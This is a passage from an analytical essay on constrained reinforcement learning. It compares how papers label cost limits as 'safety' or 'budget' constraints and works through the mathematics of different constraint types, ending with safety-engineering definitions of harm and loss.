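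In their survey, Wachi and colleagues use the word "safety" for both the cost and the threshold. The promising applications in their introduction, which include robots, driving and healthcare, are more closely tied to harm. Later they mention a safety constraint that limits the variance of the return, and they say it is particularly useful in finance. They thus bring in finance as a use for this formula, without arguing that volatile profits are dangerous.

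Kushwaha and colleagues acknowledge that a cost can measure resource usage, but they still call each threshold a safety limit. They use the symbol $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ for the set of policies that meet every limit in the model, whatever those limits measure. If the only cost is the bandwidth a drone swarm uses, then a policy that crashes the drones while keeping bandwidth under the limit belongs to $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$. They surely don't intend this, and their examples include collisions.

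Bista goes furthest towards calling ordinary performance limits safety. The safe RL chapter of Bista's textbook opens with three examples of unacceptable behaviour: a drone that flies too close to obstacles, a network controller that breaks its limits on delay, and a robot that learns by crashing repeatedly. It later describes a network that can send a company's traffic over private lines, the ordinary internet, 5G or satellite. The agent decides how to split the traffic, and a filter blocks any split that it predicts will cause too much delay, jitter (variation in delay) or data loss. Bista, who has developed such filters, calls this "a particularly clean example of safe RL".

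Bista finds the example clean because the reward covers performance and expense while a separate layer enforces the limits. This arrangement doesn't require anyone to be in danger. Late data can be dangerous if the network controls machinery, so the safety label may be right for some traffic. But Bista's examples also include bulk transfers that can tolerate delay and only need to avoid losing too much data, and for most of these a violation probably means sending a file again. Money is part of the reward here, whereas in advertising it is often what is constrained.

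A student who learns about CMDPs from Gu, Wachi, Kushwaha or Bista is taught to see them as models of safety. That student may later call an advertising budget a "safety constraint" simply because that is the technical term they know. This explanation is more innocent than a wish to make commercial work sound important, but a sample of published texts isn't enough to distinguish the two.

### Financial loss as a danger

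Villalobos-Arias and colleagues say outright that losing money can be a danger. Their introduction mentions robots that damage their equipment and, in the next sentence, portfolio management that results in "loss of assets or profit". They grade dangers by how badly the worst outcome would affect its target:

| Severity | Worst outcome | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | No real-world effect | Grid worlds and video games |
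| Low | A minor inconvenience | Bumping into a person |
| Medium | Temporary damage | A bruise; a loss on a portfolio |
| High | Permanent damage | A serious injury; bankruptcy |
| Fatal | Death or destruction | A fatal car crash |

A portfolio loss therefore gets the same grade as a bruise, and a bankruptcy the same grade as an injury that never fully heals. The grades are debatable, but they do distinguish a recoverable loss from the end of a company. A missed advertising target would presumably rank as low or medium, depending on the advertiser.

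Their 72 papers contain 178 "risk factors", meaning features of a task that the agent should avoid or mitigate. Of these, 67 had no real-world consequences, usually because the experiment was an abstract example. In 148 cases, the risk was mainly to the agent itself, for example because a fall would stop it from finishing its task. Few involved harm to other people, even though the papers were selected by searching for safety and risk. Work on business limits is therefore not the only work labelled safety that has little to do with injury.

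The mapping also suggests how financial loss came to count as a danger. Constraints were the most common approach, used in 18 papers, but none of the few papers with economic experiments used them. Those papers tended to handle risk in other ways, such as subtracting a measure of risk from the expected return. There were few of them partly because Villalobos-Arias and colleagues kept to computer science, engineering and closely related fields, remarking that economics and finance papers use the terms more informally. Still, in their sample the idea that losing money is dangerous appeared with measures of risk, and thresholds on a cost appeared in other papers. Lin and colleagues' "safety budget" for advertisers, which combines the two, dates from 2023, after the mapping's search period ended.

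### Papers that say "budget"

Wu, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba used plainer names for the same mathematics in *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (2018). An advertiser has a fixed sum for the day and wants as much value as possible from the advertising slots it wins. In the paper's CMDP, the value of the slots is the reward and the money spent is the cost.

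The Lagrange multiplier has a very direct meaning here. At a price λ per unit of spending, a slot worth $v$ that costs $c$ is worth buying if

$$v-\lambda c\ge 0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad c\le v/\lambda.$$

The auctions charge the winner the second-highest bid, so an advertiser who bids $v/\lambda$ wins the slots that cost less than that. If λ is 2, the advertiser bids 3 for a slot worth 6. Setting λ too high lowers bids and leaves some of the money unspent, while setting it too low uses up the money early, so the advertiser misses good slots later in the day. Wu and colleagues train an agent to adjust λ every 15 minutes, by at most 8 per cent up or down.

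Bidding stops when the money is gone, so spending mistakes lose the advertiser opportunities but don't break the constraint, and there is little to call "unsafe". When Wu and colleagues rewarded the agent for the value it won in each 15-minute period, it spent too much too early and reached only 0.418 of the best possible value. It reached 0.893 when they rewarded each decision with the highest whole-day total that had followed it so far. Wu and colleagues describe the early spending as a suboptimal solution, though another author might have called it unsafe exploration.

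They also call the task a knapsack problem, after the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. A related branch of theory is called "bandits with knapsacks". In it, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and resource use, and has to stop when a resource, such as stock for sale or advertising money, runs out. The word "knapsack" refers to capacity and doesn't imply danger.

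The payment service Alipay had a similar problem with coupons. In *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023, first presented in 2019), Xiao, Lv and colleagues want customers to use as many coupons as possible within a total budget. They prove that the total cost never rises when λ rises, so they can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. If the range is 0 to 8, they try 4, and if the coupons still cost too much, they try 6.

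Xiao and colleagues call their coupon limit a budget constraint and use the word "safety" for a different concern, the risk of running an untested policy in a live business. They write that a company must evaluate a new policy on past data before launch "to ensure the safety", and they point out that the company cannot recover money once it has handed it out. This concern is similar to the online shop owner's fear of losing income to an experiment.

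*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for the Dynamic Inventory Routing Problem* (Hasturk, Roodbergen and colleagues, 2025) plans deliveries of hydrogen from a supplier to as many as 15 customers with up to six vehicles. The limits are fleet size and the storage capacity of the supplier and the customers. The title uses "constrained", although a safety label would have been easy to justify because hydrogen is highly flammable.

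The mathematics also differs, because Hasturk and colleagues restrict each decision rather than put a threshold on a total cost. Their program chooses only among deliveries that the vehicles and storage allow, so it cannot break a limit and then learn from the mistake. Running out of hydrogen counts as a lost sale, one of the expenses the program is designed to reduce. "Constrained reinforcement learning" is more neutral than "safe reinforcement learning", but it too covers more than one kind of problem.

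### Harmful text and spent tokens

Language models make the comparison easier, because researchers apply both kinds of limit to them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes helpfulness the reward and harmfulness the cost. Wachi and colleagues describe it as a representative way to balance the two.

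*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly treats the model's choice of words as a series of decisions in a CMDP, with constraints on harmful behaviours. In both cases, the label describes what the cost is meant to limit.

Tokens are also a resource, since every token takes computing time and therefore money. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) uses a CMDP to shorten the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The agent earns a reward only if the whole episode stays within the cost limit. The paper describes this as "constrained" and "efficient". *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "budget" for the fixed sum an agent can spend on calls to outside tools, such as a search service.

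The word "budget" doesn't always refer to money either. *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) is about training a small model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. It limits how far the small model's output may depart from the teacher's and calls this limit a "budget". In one version of the theory, an episode that exceeds the budget gets a return of minus infinity, even though exceeding it means only that the small model imitated the teacher poorly.

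*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest links to the safety literature. Its agents write code to carry out users' requests, or move through a simple grid world. At every turn, the agent is told how many tokens, tool calls or steps it has left. Lamb and colleagues cite Altman and Achiam, and for limits on the probability of a violation they cite Geibel and Wysotzki, whose "error states" García and Fernández adopted. But in their own terms, an agent that breaks the limit "overspends", and one that stays within it shows "compliance".

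Some of their design choices also suit a resource better than a hazard. Most of their methods let the agent overspend during training, because it can still learn how to solve the task from a run that is too long. One method raises the penalty as overspending becomes more frequent but caps it at 1, the reward for success, so an agent that succeeds after overspending never scores lower than one that fails within its allowance. This is sensible for tokens, since an answer that goes slightly over budget may be better than none. If the limit applied to injuries instead, an agent that finished the task but hurt someone would never score lower than one that failed without hurting anyone.

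Another method in the same comparison gives every overspending run a score of −1, even if it solves the task, so a run that fails within the allowance always scores higher. This method generally produced the best compliance, and it is closer to what one would want near people. Lamb and colleagues describe both methods in budget terms, so a reader has to check the penalties to see how strictly each one treats a violation.

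### The labels side by side

| Work | Examples or application | What the cost measures | Main label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Robot energy, phone plan, car accidents, drone damage | Resource use or damage | Constrained |
| Low and Kumar | Traffic signals | Whatever makes an episode "unsafe" | Safe |
| Gu and colleagues | Robots, driving, false information | Left open | Safe |
| Wachi and colleagues | Robots, driving, healthcare, toxic text | Left open | Safe |
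| Kushwaha and colleagues | Robots, driving, healthcare | Unsafe behaviour or resource use | Safe |
| Bista | Drones, robots, network control | Collisions, low battery, interference, delay | Safe |
| Villalobos-Arias and colleagues | Damaged robots, investment losses | Any undesirable outcome | Safe |
| Wu and colleagues | Advertising auctions | Money spent | Budget-constrained |
| Xiao and colleagues | Coupons | Money spent | Constrained |
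| Hasturk and colleagues | Hydrogen deliveries | No CMDP cost; fixed limits on vehicles and storage | Constrained |
| *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* | Language-model behaviour | Harmful behaviour | Safe |
| *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* | Shorter reasoning | Tokens | Constrained, efficient |
| *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* | Agents that pay for tools | Money spent on tool calls | Budget-constrained |
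| *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* | Imitating a larger model | Departure from the teacher | Constrained |
| Lamb and colleagues | Coding agents, grid world | Tokens, tool calls or steps | Budget-aware |

Most of the writers who use "safe" broadly in this sample write about constraints in general. They need one name for every kind of limit, and safety is the most compelling example. Those who write about a single application usually have a more exact word, such as "budget" or "tokens". This may explain part of the pattern, but "constrained" would work just as well as a general name, as Liu and colleagues show.

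The pattern also has exceptions outside the sample. *Safe Online Bid Optimization*, from 2022, limits an advertiser's budget, as the Alibaba group did four years earlier, and adds a limit on return on investment. Its title uses "safe", although the name "budget-constrained bidding" was already in use for the budget part of the problem.

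## What the mathematics treats alike and what it leaves out

Authors can call the same limit a budget or a safety constraint because the label doesn't change the CMDP. The consequences can be seen even in a problem with only two actions.

### Two actions and one threshold

Suppose an agent makes one decision per episode. Action A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 2, and action B earns 4 at no cost. The threshold on the expected cost is 1. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, then

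$$J_r = 10p+4(1-p)=4+6p,\qquad J_c=2p.$$

The constraint $2p\le 1$ caps $p$ at one half. The reward rises with $p$, so the best policy chooses A and B with equal probability. Its average reward is 7 and its average cost is exactly 1. The Lagrange multiplier is the penalty per unit of cost that makes A and B equally good. Setting $10-2\lambda=4$ gives $\lambda=3$.

Suppose that rewards and costs are both in thousands of euros. A firm has authorised an average spend of 1,000 euros per campaign, and the agent spends all of it. Few managers would object, because unspent money wins no customers. Suppose instead that the cost counts injuries. The calculation is the same, so the best policy injures one person per episode on average. A more careful policy, which chooses A four times in ten, earns 6.4 and injures 0.8 people, so it ranks lower.

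When a constraint binds, meaning that the agent could earn more without it, the optimal policy uses the whole allowance. For example, Ma and Makowski's best policy filled the queue up to its bound. Bista calls the expected total cost "safety usage", a term that implies safety is a supply that gets used up.

The multiplier is an exchange rate between reward and cost. For any threshold $d$ between 0 and 2, the best reward is $4+3d$, so the multiplier is 3 and raising the threshold by one unit adds 3 to the reward. If the cost is money, another 1,000 euros of spending would earn 3,000, and the firm should probably raise the budget. If the cost is injuries, the same multiplier means that the firm gives up 3,000 euros for each injury it avoids by tightening the threshold.

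That figure doesn't measure how bad an injury is. If A earned 100 instead of 10, the multiplier would be 48, because avoiding A would mean giving up more. Beja preferred a limit in 1969 because nobody could put a price on a failure. A limit spares the designer from choosing a price, but the solution still contains one. Publishing that price might be worthwhile, because a manager who learns that the firm is saving 3,000 euros per injury may decide the threshold is too high.

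When the price is exactly 3, A and B score the same, as does every mixture of them, so the price alone doesn't determine the policy. The agent always prefers A at 2.9 and B at 3.1. An algorithm that keeps adjusting the price can therefore swing between a policy whose cost is twice the threshold and one whose cost is zero. *AutoCost* (2023) reports that trained policies oscillate around the cost limit, though this may have other causes too. A firm can make up for overspending one week by underspending the next, but a week with fewer injuries doesn't help the people injured the week before.

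Even the ideal policy, which chooses between A and B by a fair coin flip, exceeds the limit of 1 half the time, because every episode in which the agent chooses A has a cost of 2. If the limit applied to each episode separately, the agent could choose only B and would earn 4.

### Which episodes have to comply

The table lists several ways researchers write a limit. $C$ is the total cost of an episode, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and the threshold $d$ is 1. The last two columns show each limit applied to the two-action problem.

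| Constraint | Formula | How often the agent may choose A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$ | 50% | 7 |
| Chance, with $\delta=0.05$ | $\Pr(C>d)\le\delta$ | 5% | 4.3 |
| Conditional value at risk, with $\alpha=0.1$ | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$ | 5% | 4.3 |
| Almost sure | $\Pr(C\le d)=1$ | Never | 4 |
| Per state | $\Pr(c_t\le d \text{ for all } t)=1$ | Never | 4 |
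| At every moment | $\Pr\big(\sum_{k\le t}c_k\le d \text{ for all } t\big)=1$ | Never | 4 |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, where $\alpha$ is the share of episodes that count as the worst:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes do not exceed. If the agent chooses A in 5 per cent of episodes, the worst tenth is half A and half B, and its average cost is 1. The chance constraint gives the same answer here only by coincidence, because it limits how often the cost exceeds the threshold, while CVaR also depends on how far the cost exceeds it. If A cost 20 instead of 2, the chance constraint would still allow it in 5 per cent of episodes, but the CVaR constraint would allow it in only 0.5 per cent.

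In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) compared the average cost of all episodes with the average cost of the worst tenth. They ran five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a threshold of 25 on the total cost of an episode. Across the nine combinations of algorithm and task that they report, the average cost of the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the threshold. Only one combination had an overall average cost below the threshold, at 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139. Its return was 2.9, compared with returns of about 25 for three other algorithms on the same task.

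Tetteh and Fleming also tried stricter constraints. On a navigation task with many hazards, the return collapsed before the tail came under the threshold. In two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods controlled the tail while keeping a good return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on whether the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In the two-action problem, strictness reduces the reward by 3 units because B earns 4. If B earned nothing, strictness would reduce it by 5.

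CVaR comes from finance. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) used it to choose advertisements for individual customers while keeping the worst-case revenue above a company's yearly target. They discount future costs in their CVaR problem, explaining that emphasising current costs is more intuitive in finance and marketing. They do not discount costs in their chance-constrained problem, because engineers use such constraints for overall safety and "future threats are often as important as the current one".

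This is a rare case of authors changing the formula because of what the cost represents. A firm may have good reason to discount later spending, since it can invest the money until then. But an injury to a worker is just as bad if it happens later. The usual CMDP still discounts costs of every kind.

A per-state constraint applies to each step separately. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call such constraints essential for autonomous driving and robot manipulation. They suit hazards where exceeding the limit once causes harm, such as too much torque in a joint. But they are not always stricter than a limit on the total. If A incurred 1 unit of cost in each of two steps, a per-step limit of 1 would let the agent choose A every time. A per-step limit would therefore be a poor way to limit radiation, because small doses add up.

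The limit that applies at every moment comes from *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024). Their example is a self-driving car that must find the fastest route between two cities without running out of fuel. The cost is the fuel used, the limit is the capacity of the tank, and refuelling counts as a negative cost. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres and the car would burn 60 before reaching a station where it can take on 30. After refuelling, the net total would be 30 litres, which satisfies a limit of 50 on the final total, but the car would have run out of fuel before reaching the station. McMahan and Zhu object to limits on averages for the same reason: "our car cannot run on expected or future gas".

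McMahan and Zhu add that the route should also be safe, and that one can model many safety considerations "similarly". The same inequality can limit injuries, but nothing offsets an injury as refuelling offsets fuel use. If an agent could receive a negative cost for preventing an accident, it could cause one accident, prevent another and end with a total cost of zero. Wachi and colleagues exclude this by requiring every cost to be non-negative, an assumption they call important for their theory. The running total then never falls, so an almost-sure limit on the final total is equivalent to a limit at every moment.

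An expected limit suits a budget that its owner can top up or pool over many episodes, such as a firm's spending across a hundred campaigns. A limit at every moment suits a tank, a battery or a cash balance, which an agent can refill along the way but cannot take below zero. For irreversible harm, the natural choices are an almost-sure limit of zero or a set of states the agent must never enter. A chance constraint is a compromise for cases where some risk is unavoidable. Chow and colleagues recommend it when there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle.

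### Budgets that run down

To keep every episode under a threshold, an agent has to keep count. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do this by making the remaining allowance part of the state. They call the threshold $d$ the "safety budget". The remaining budget $z$ starts at $d$ and falls with each cost $l$:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-l(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_l},\qquad z_0=d.$$

Dividing by the cost discount factor, $\gamma_l$, makes the count match a discounted total. If $z$ drops below zero, the agent receives a large penalty, in theory an infinite one, at every remaining step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then solve the problem without a multiplier, and the agent can learn to be bold when plenty of budget remains and careful when little does.

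To motivate the method, Sootla and colleagues write that an aircraft landing that succeeds with probability 0.99 may not be good enough, and that a car that stays in its lane only "on average" could cause a catastrophe. Their experiments test milder constraints. In one, the agent swings up a pendulum and incurs a cost for approaching an unsafe angle, with a budget of 30 per episode. The new method stayed within the budget in every test episode, whereas the standard methods exceeded it in some. But the agent was still free to use up to 30 units each time. Such an allowance might be reasonable for minutes an aircraft spends outside the ideal approach path, but not for crashes.

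In one of their control experiments, Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from an agent that had to balance a double pendulum. Its safety costs fell well below the threshold, and it performed the task worse. They write that this agent "hedges its bets by not using the whole safety budget". Underspending like this would clearly be a fault if the budget were advertising money, but some people would prefer the agent that hedged if the hazard were real.

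An agent can still use up its whole limit when the limit is guaranteed to hold in every episode. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, give the agent a "total damage budget" of Δ units that it may never exceed. In their illustration, going left earns reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. The optimal policy goes left exactly Δ times and then right, so it does all the damage the budget allows.

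*Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar's paper for the 2026 ICAPS conference on automated planning, also tracks a changing budget but keeps the usual limit on expected cost. The agent may take an action only if the lowest expected cost that can follow from it fits within the current budget. Subtracting each cost from the budget is enough when nothing is random, but fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the budget is 1 and an action costs nothing now, but leads with equal probability to a state where the agent must incur at least 2 more units of cost or to one where it can avoid any further cost. The expected cost is 1, so the agent may take the action. If it reaches the first state, it needs 2 but still has a budget of 1, so no permitted action remains.

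Their solution is to update the budget δ by

$$\delta'=V_C^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $Q_C^*(s,a)$ is the lowest expected cost after the action and $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the state that actually follows. Without discounting, the budget in the example rises to 2 after bad luck and falls to 0 after good luck. The average is still 1, so the original constraint holds.

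The rule lets lucky episodes offset unlucky ones. A firm that runs many campaigns can do this with money, because it keeps the surplus from one campaign and bears the shortfall from another. Brahmanage and Kumar test their method on tasks including ship navigation in the crowded Singapore Strait, using records of past voyages because nobody can let a ship learn by trial and error there. Offsetting is harder to justify in such a setting if the constraint limits the risk of collision, since one crew's safe passage doesn't compensate another crew for a dangerous one.

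*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a limit for the next step from the remaining budget, the number of steps left and the context. If the budget were simply split evenly, 6 units left for three steps would give a limit of 2, and the limit would rise to 3 if the next step used none of the budget. This is sensible for an advertiser, who can bid more in the evening after saving money in the morning, but a driver's caution earlier in the day doesn't justify more danger in the last mile.

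### What the shared model provides

In return for treating every cost alike, researchers get a body of theory and software that works for all of them. The main theoretical result concerns duality. The original problem is to find the best reward under the constraint. The dual problem is to find the price that makes the best penalised reward as low as possible. In the two-action problem, the best penalised reward at price λ is

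$$g(\lambda)=\max(10-2\lambda,\;4)+\lambda,$$

which is 10 at a price of 0, 7 at a price of 3, and 8 at a price of 4. Its lowest value, 7, equals the best reward under the constraint. In general, the dual value could be higher than anything a permitted policy can achieve, and the difference is the duality gap. If the agent had to choose the same action every time, the best permitted reward would be 4, the dual value would still be 7, and the gap would be 3.

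Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for a wide class of CMDPs, even though the problem is not convex in the policy and convexity is what usually rules out such gaps. Their proof describes a policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each state and action. The average of two such sets of shares always belongs to some policy, and reward and cost are both weighted sums of the shares. So if one policy has a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0, some policy has a reward of 7 and a cost of 1, however complicated the environment. They also show that a neural network loses little compared with the best possible policy, provided it can approximate policies closely enough.

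In practice, an algorithm can search for the right multipliers, which weight the constraints against the reward, and solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for each set it tries. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained problems are no harder than ordinary ones, apart from the "relatively simple task" of finding the multipliers. The same proof covers advertising, batteries and robot arms. Paternain and colleagues list staying within a region alongside not running out of battery as objectives an agent might have.

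The result has limits, and these also apply to every kind of cost. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that a duality gap can reappear when the constraint has to hold across a range of possible environments rather than one. This matters most when people are very unsure how the world will respond, which is often when they worry about harm.

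Thresholds are also easier to interpret than weights. Paternain and colleagues point out that varying either one traces out the same set of best trade-offs, so in principle a designer could use either, but a weight has no straightforward relation to the behaviour it produces. A client can check a limit of 1,000 euros per campaign, and a regulator can dispute a limit of one injury in a million trips, but neither can learn much from a penalty weight of 3. This may be the best argument for stating safety requirements as constraints, and it applies equally well to budgets.

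A method developed for one use can also serve the other. Sootla and colleagues trained an agent on randomly chosen budgets between 5 and 100, and it could then stay within budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining. They developed this for safety, but Lin and colleagues wanted the same ability for advertisers who change their targets from day to day.

### When the threshold is zero

The injury version of the two-action problem makes the CMDP look less strict than it can be, because nobody has to accept a threshold of one injury. If costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero means that the cost is zero in every episode, apart from events of probability zero, because any positive cost with a positive probability would raise the average above zero. At a threshold of zero, the expected, CVaR, almost-sure, per-state and every-moment limits therefore all rule out injuries, and each leaves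 only action B.

Much of the trouble therefore comes from how people use the model. A designer can set the threshold to zero, turn off discounting, and give each kind of harm a separate cost. The designer can also discourage the agent from using its full allowance by subtracting 4 from the reward for every injury. A then scores 2 and B scores 4, so the agent chooses B even where the threshold would permit A. The model can therefore represent the goal of causing as few injuries as possible while never exceeding a set limit.

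Zero is sometimes the wrong threshold, however. A car on a public road always has some chance of hurting someone, so a strict limit of zero would only permit it to stay parked. A small positive threshold is more honest in such cases. The injury example is disturbing because of the size of its threshold, not because the threshold is above zero.

A threshold of zero is also harder for the algorithms. Paternain and colleagues' theorem assumes Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to meet the constraint with room to spare. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) defends such assumptions on the grounds that real applications commonly have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. That is true of an advertiser, who can simply not bid, but less so of an aircraft already in the air. If the threshold is zero, even a do-nothing policy has no room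 to spare, because no policy can have a cost below zero.

The careful policy's room below the threshold limits how large the multiplier can get. In *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022), the bound on the multiplier is the reward that the policy gives up, divided by its room. In the two-action problem, B gives up 3 units of reward and has 1 unit of room, so the multiplier is at most 3. With no room, the formula gives no bound. This does no harm in such a small problem, where any multiplier above 3 selects B. But for agents that learn from a fixed set of data, *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that no method can ensure zero violation without Slater's condition.

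In *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) set the limit to zero on a Safety Gym task, and none of the standard algorithms settled on a policy without violations. They blame the usual cost signal, which is 1 after a dangerous action and 0 otherwise. An agent learns about danger from this signal only by experiencing it, and loses that information once it stops experiencing danger. They say most studies therefore allow a small tolerance. *AutoCost* describes setting the limit below zero as a remedy. At a limit of −1, which no policy can meet, one algorithm stopped taking dangerous actions, but its performance dropped sharply.

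Ma and colleagues had more success by changing the cost. Their "safety index" rises as a vehicle gets closer to an obstacle and as it approaches faster, so it signals danger before a collision. The final policies had no violations in any test environment, including one that used a real controller from an autonomous vehicle. The method still uses multipliers, so it belongs to the same family, but it relies on knowledge about collisions that would not help someone set a constraint on an advertising budget.

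*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the requirement that a system never fail as a separate problem, a limiting class of CMDPs in which the budget is exactly zero. It uses a filter that replaces any action that might make failure inescapable. The paper proves that an agent trained with a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when it has to, can eventually do as well as the best policy that never fails. This removes one common objection to strict limits, that they must reduce performance more than safety itself requires. However, a perfect filter is hard to build because it requires knowing every state from which the system can still stay safe.

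### What no threshold records

In the usual version of Wachi and colleagues' model, a cost function, a discount factor and a threshold fully specify the constraint. Two problems that share these three items, the reward and the environment have the same solutions. The three items leave out several facts that most people would want to know before calling a policy safe.

The mathematics leaves out who is harmed, because an average pools everyone together. Suppose the agent in the two-action problem runs a factory with equal numbers of day and night shifts, and always chooses B by day and A by night. It earns 7 and causes one injury per shift on average, just like the coin toss, but all the injured people work at night. Something similar happened in Sootla and colleagues' double-pendulum test, where the standard algorithms kept the average cost within the limit by favouring the task from some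 starting positions and safety from others. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a single multiplier pools the risk over all states and cannot guarantee the safety of any particular one.

Designers can avoid this pooling by giving each group a separate cost and threshold, or each state its own multiplier, but they have to think of doing so and know which groups to separate. The pooling is harmless for a firm that spends its own money, because the same owner pays whichever campaign goes over budget.

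The three items also leave out whether anyone can undo the damage or make up for it. A platform that overspends an advertiser's money can refund it in full, but an employer who pays compensation to an injured worker can't restore a lost hand. If both losses have a cost of 1, the model treats them as equal. A designer could give the injury a cost of 1,000, so that the threshold allows fewer injuries, but the model would still treat one injury as equal to 1,000 overspends. Ending the episode in a permanent failure state comes closer to representing irreversible harm, since the agent then loses all later reward. García and Fernández's helicopter crashes and bankruptcies both end the episode in this way, which is a reason to group them together.

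The mathematics also leaves out consent. An advertiser usually chooses the target that the bidding program must meet. Kushwaha and colleagues give a medical example in which a program recommends treatment subject to a limit δ on the probability that the patient dies. A patient who has discussed the risks and accepted a δ of 2 per cent is in a very different position from one whose hospital chose the number without asking, but the constraint is $\Pr[\text{death}]\le 0.02$ for both. The constraint would also take the same form for people who get no benefit from the system, such as a pedestrian whom a delivery robot might hit.

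Finally, a threshold covers only the hazards that somebody has listed, and everything else has a cost of zero. Suppose the factory gains an action D, which earns 9 and injures nobody but releases solvent into a river. The agent will stop using B and alternate between A and D, averaging 9.5. The constraint still holds, but it is also the reason the agent uses D, since an unconstrained agent would always choose A. Critics have cases like this in mind when they say that constraints only move the alignment problem.

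Recent surveys acknowledge the gap. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists misspecified costs among the weaknesses of methods that limit an expected cost. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that SafeVLA, a robot training method, reduced safety costs in simulation and worked in some real-world tests, but cautions that such results "do not establish safety against untested risks".

Omissions are a smaller problem when the cost is money. A firm may forget to budget for an item, but the payment still appears in its accounts and reduces the same balance as every other payment. Harms have no common unit or record. A sensor that counts collisions will not detect solvent in a river, so a low total may mean only that the relevant harm was not measured.

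## What safety engineers count as a loss

A safety engineer starts by listing what a system could damage and who it could hurt. Ray and colleagues appealed to safety engineering in 2019 when they argued for constraints, so the field's definitions are a fair test of what "safety" can cover. Some definitions cover only harm to people, property and the environment. Others include failed missions and dissatisfied customers, but they are part of a procedure that involves much more than choosing a cost function and a threshold.

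### Harm, mishap and loss

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, for people who write technical standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe product can still hurt someone. What counts as tolerable depends on society's current values. Under the guide, standards writers should also distinguish safety from quality.

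The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers know as MIL-STD-882E, applies to military systems from design to disposal. It defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or occupational illness, the loss of equipment or property or damage to it, or environmental damage. An unintended event with such a result is a mishap, and a hazard is a condition that could lead to one. (The department amended the standard in 2023, as part of an effort to reduce harm to civilians, according to slides from NDIA, a defence industry association.)

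Money is missing from the department's definition of safety but appears in its four categories of severity:

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
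| Marginal | At least one lost working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A hazard belongs to a category if it could cause any one of the results in that category's row. A fire that could destroy $10 million of equipment in an empty building is catastrophic, and so is an accident that could kill someone. The department defines monetary loss as the cost of a mishap: repairs and replacements, cleanup and environmental liabilities, the cost of injuries, and any fines. Going $10 million over budget on an aircraft is not a mishap, so the overrun does not count as a monetary loss.

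The department describes system safety as the pursuit of acceptable risk within the constraints of effectiveness, time and cost, so its budget limits how much safety its engineers can buy. In Lin and colleagues' advertising paper, by contrast, the safety requirement is to meet a financial target.

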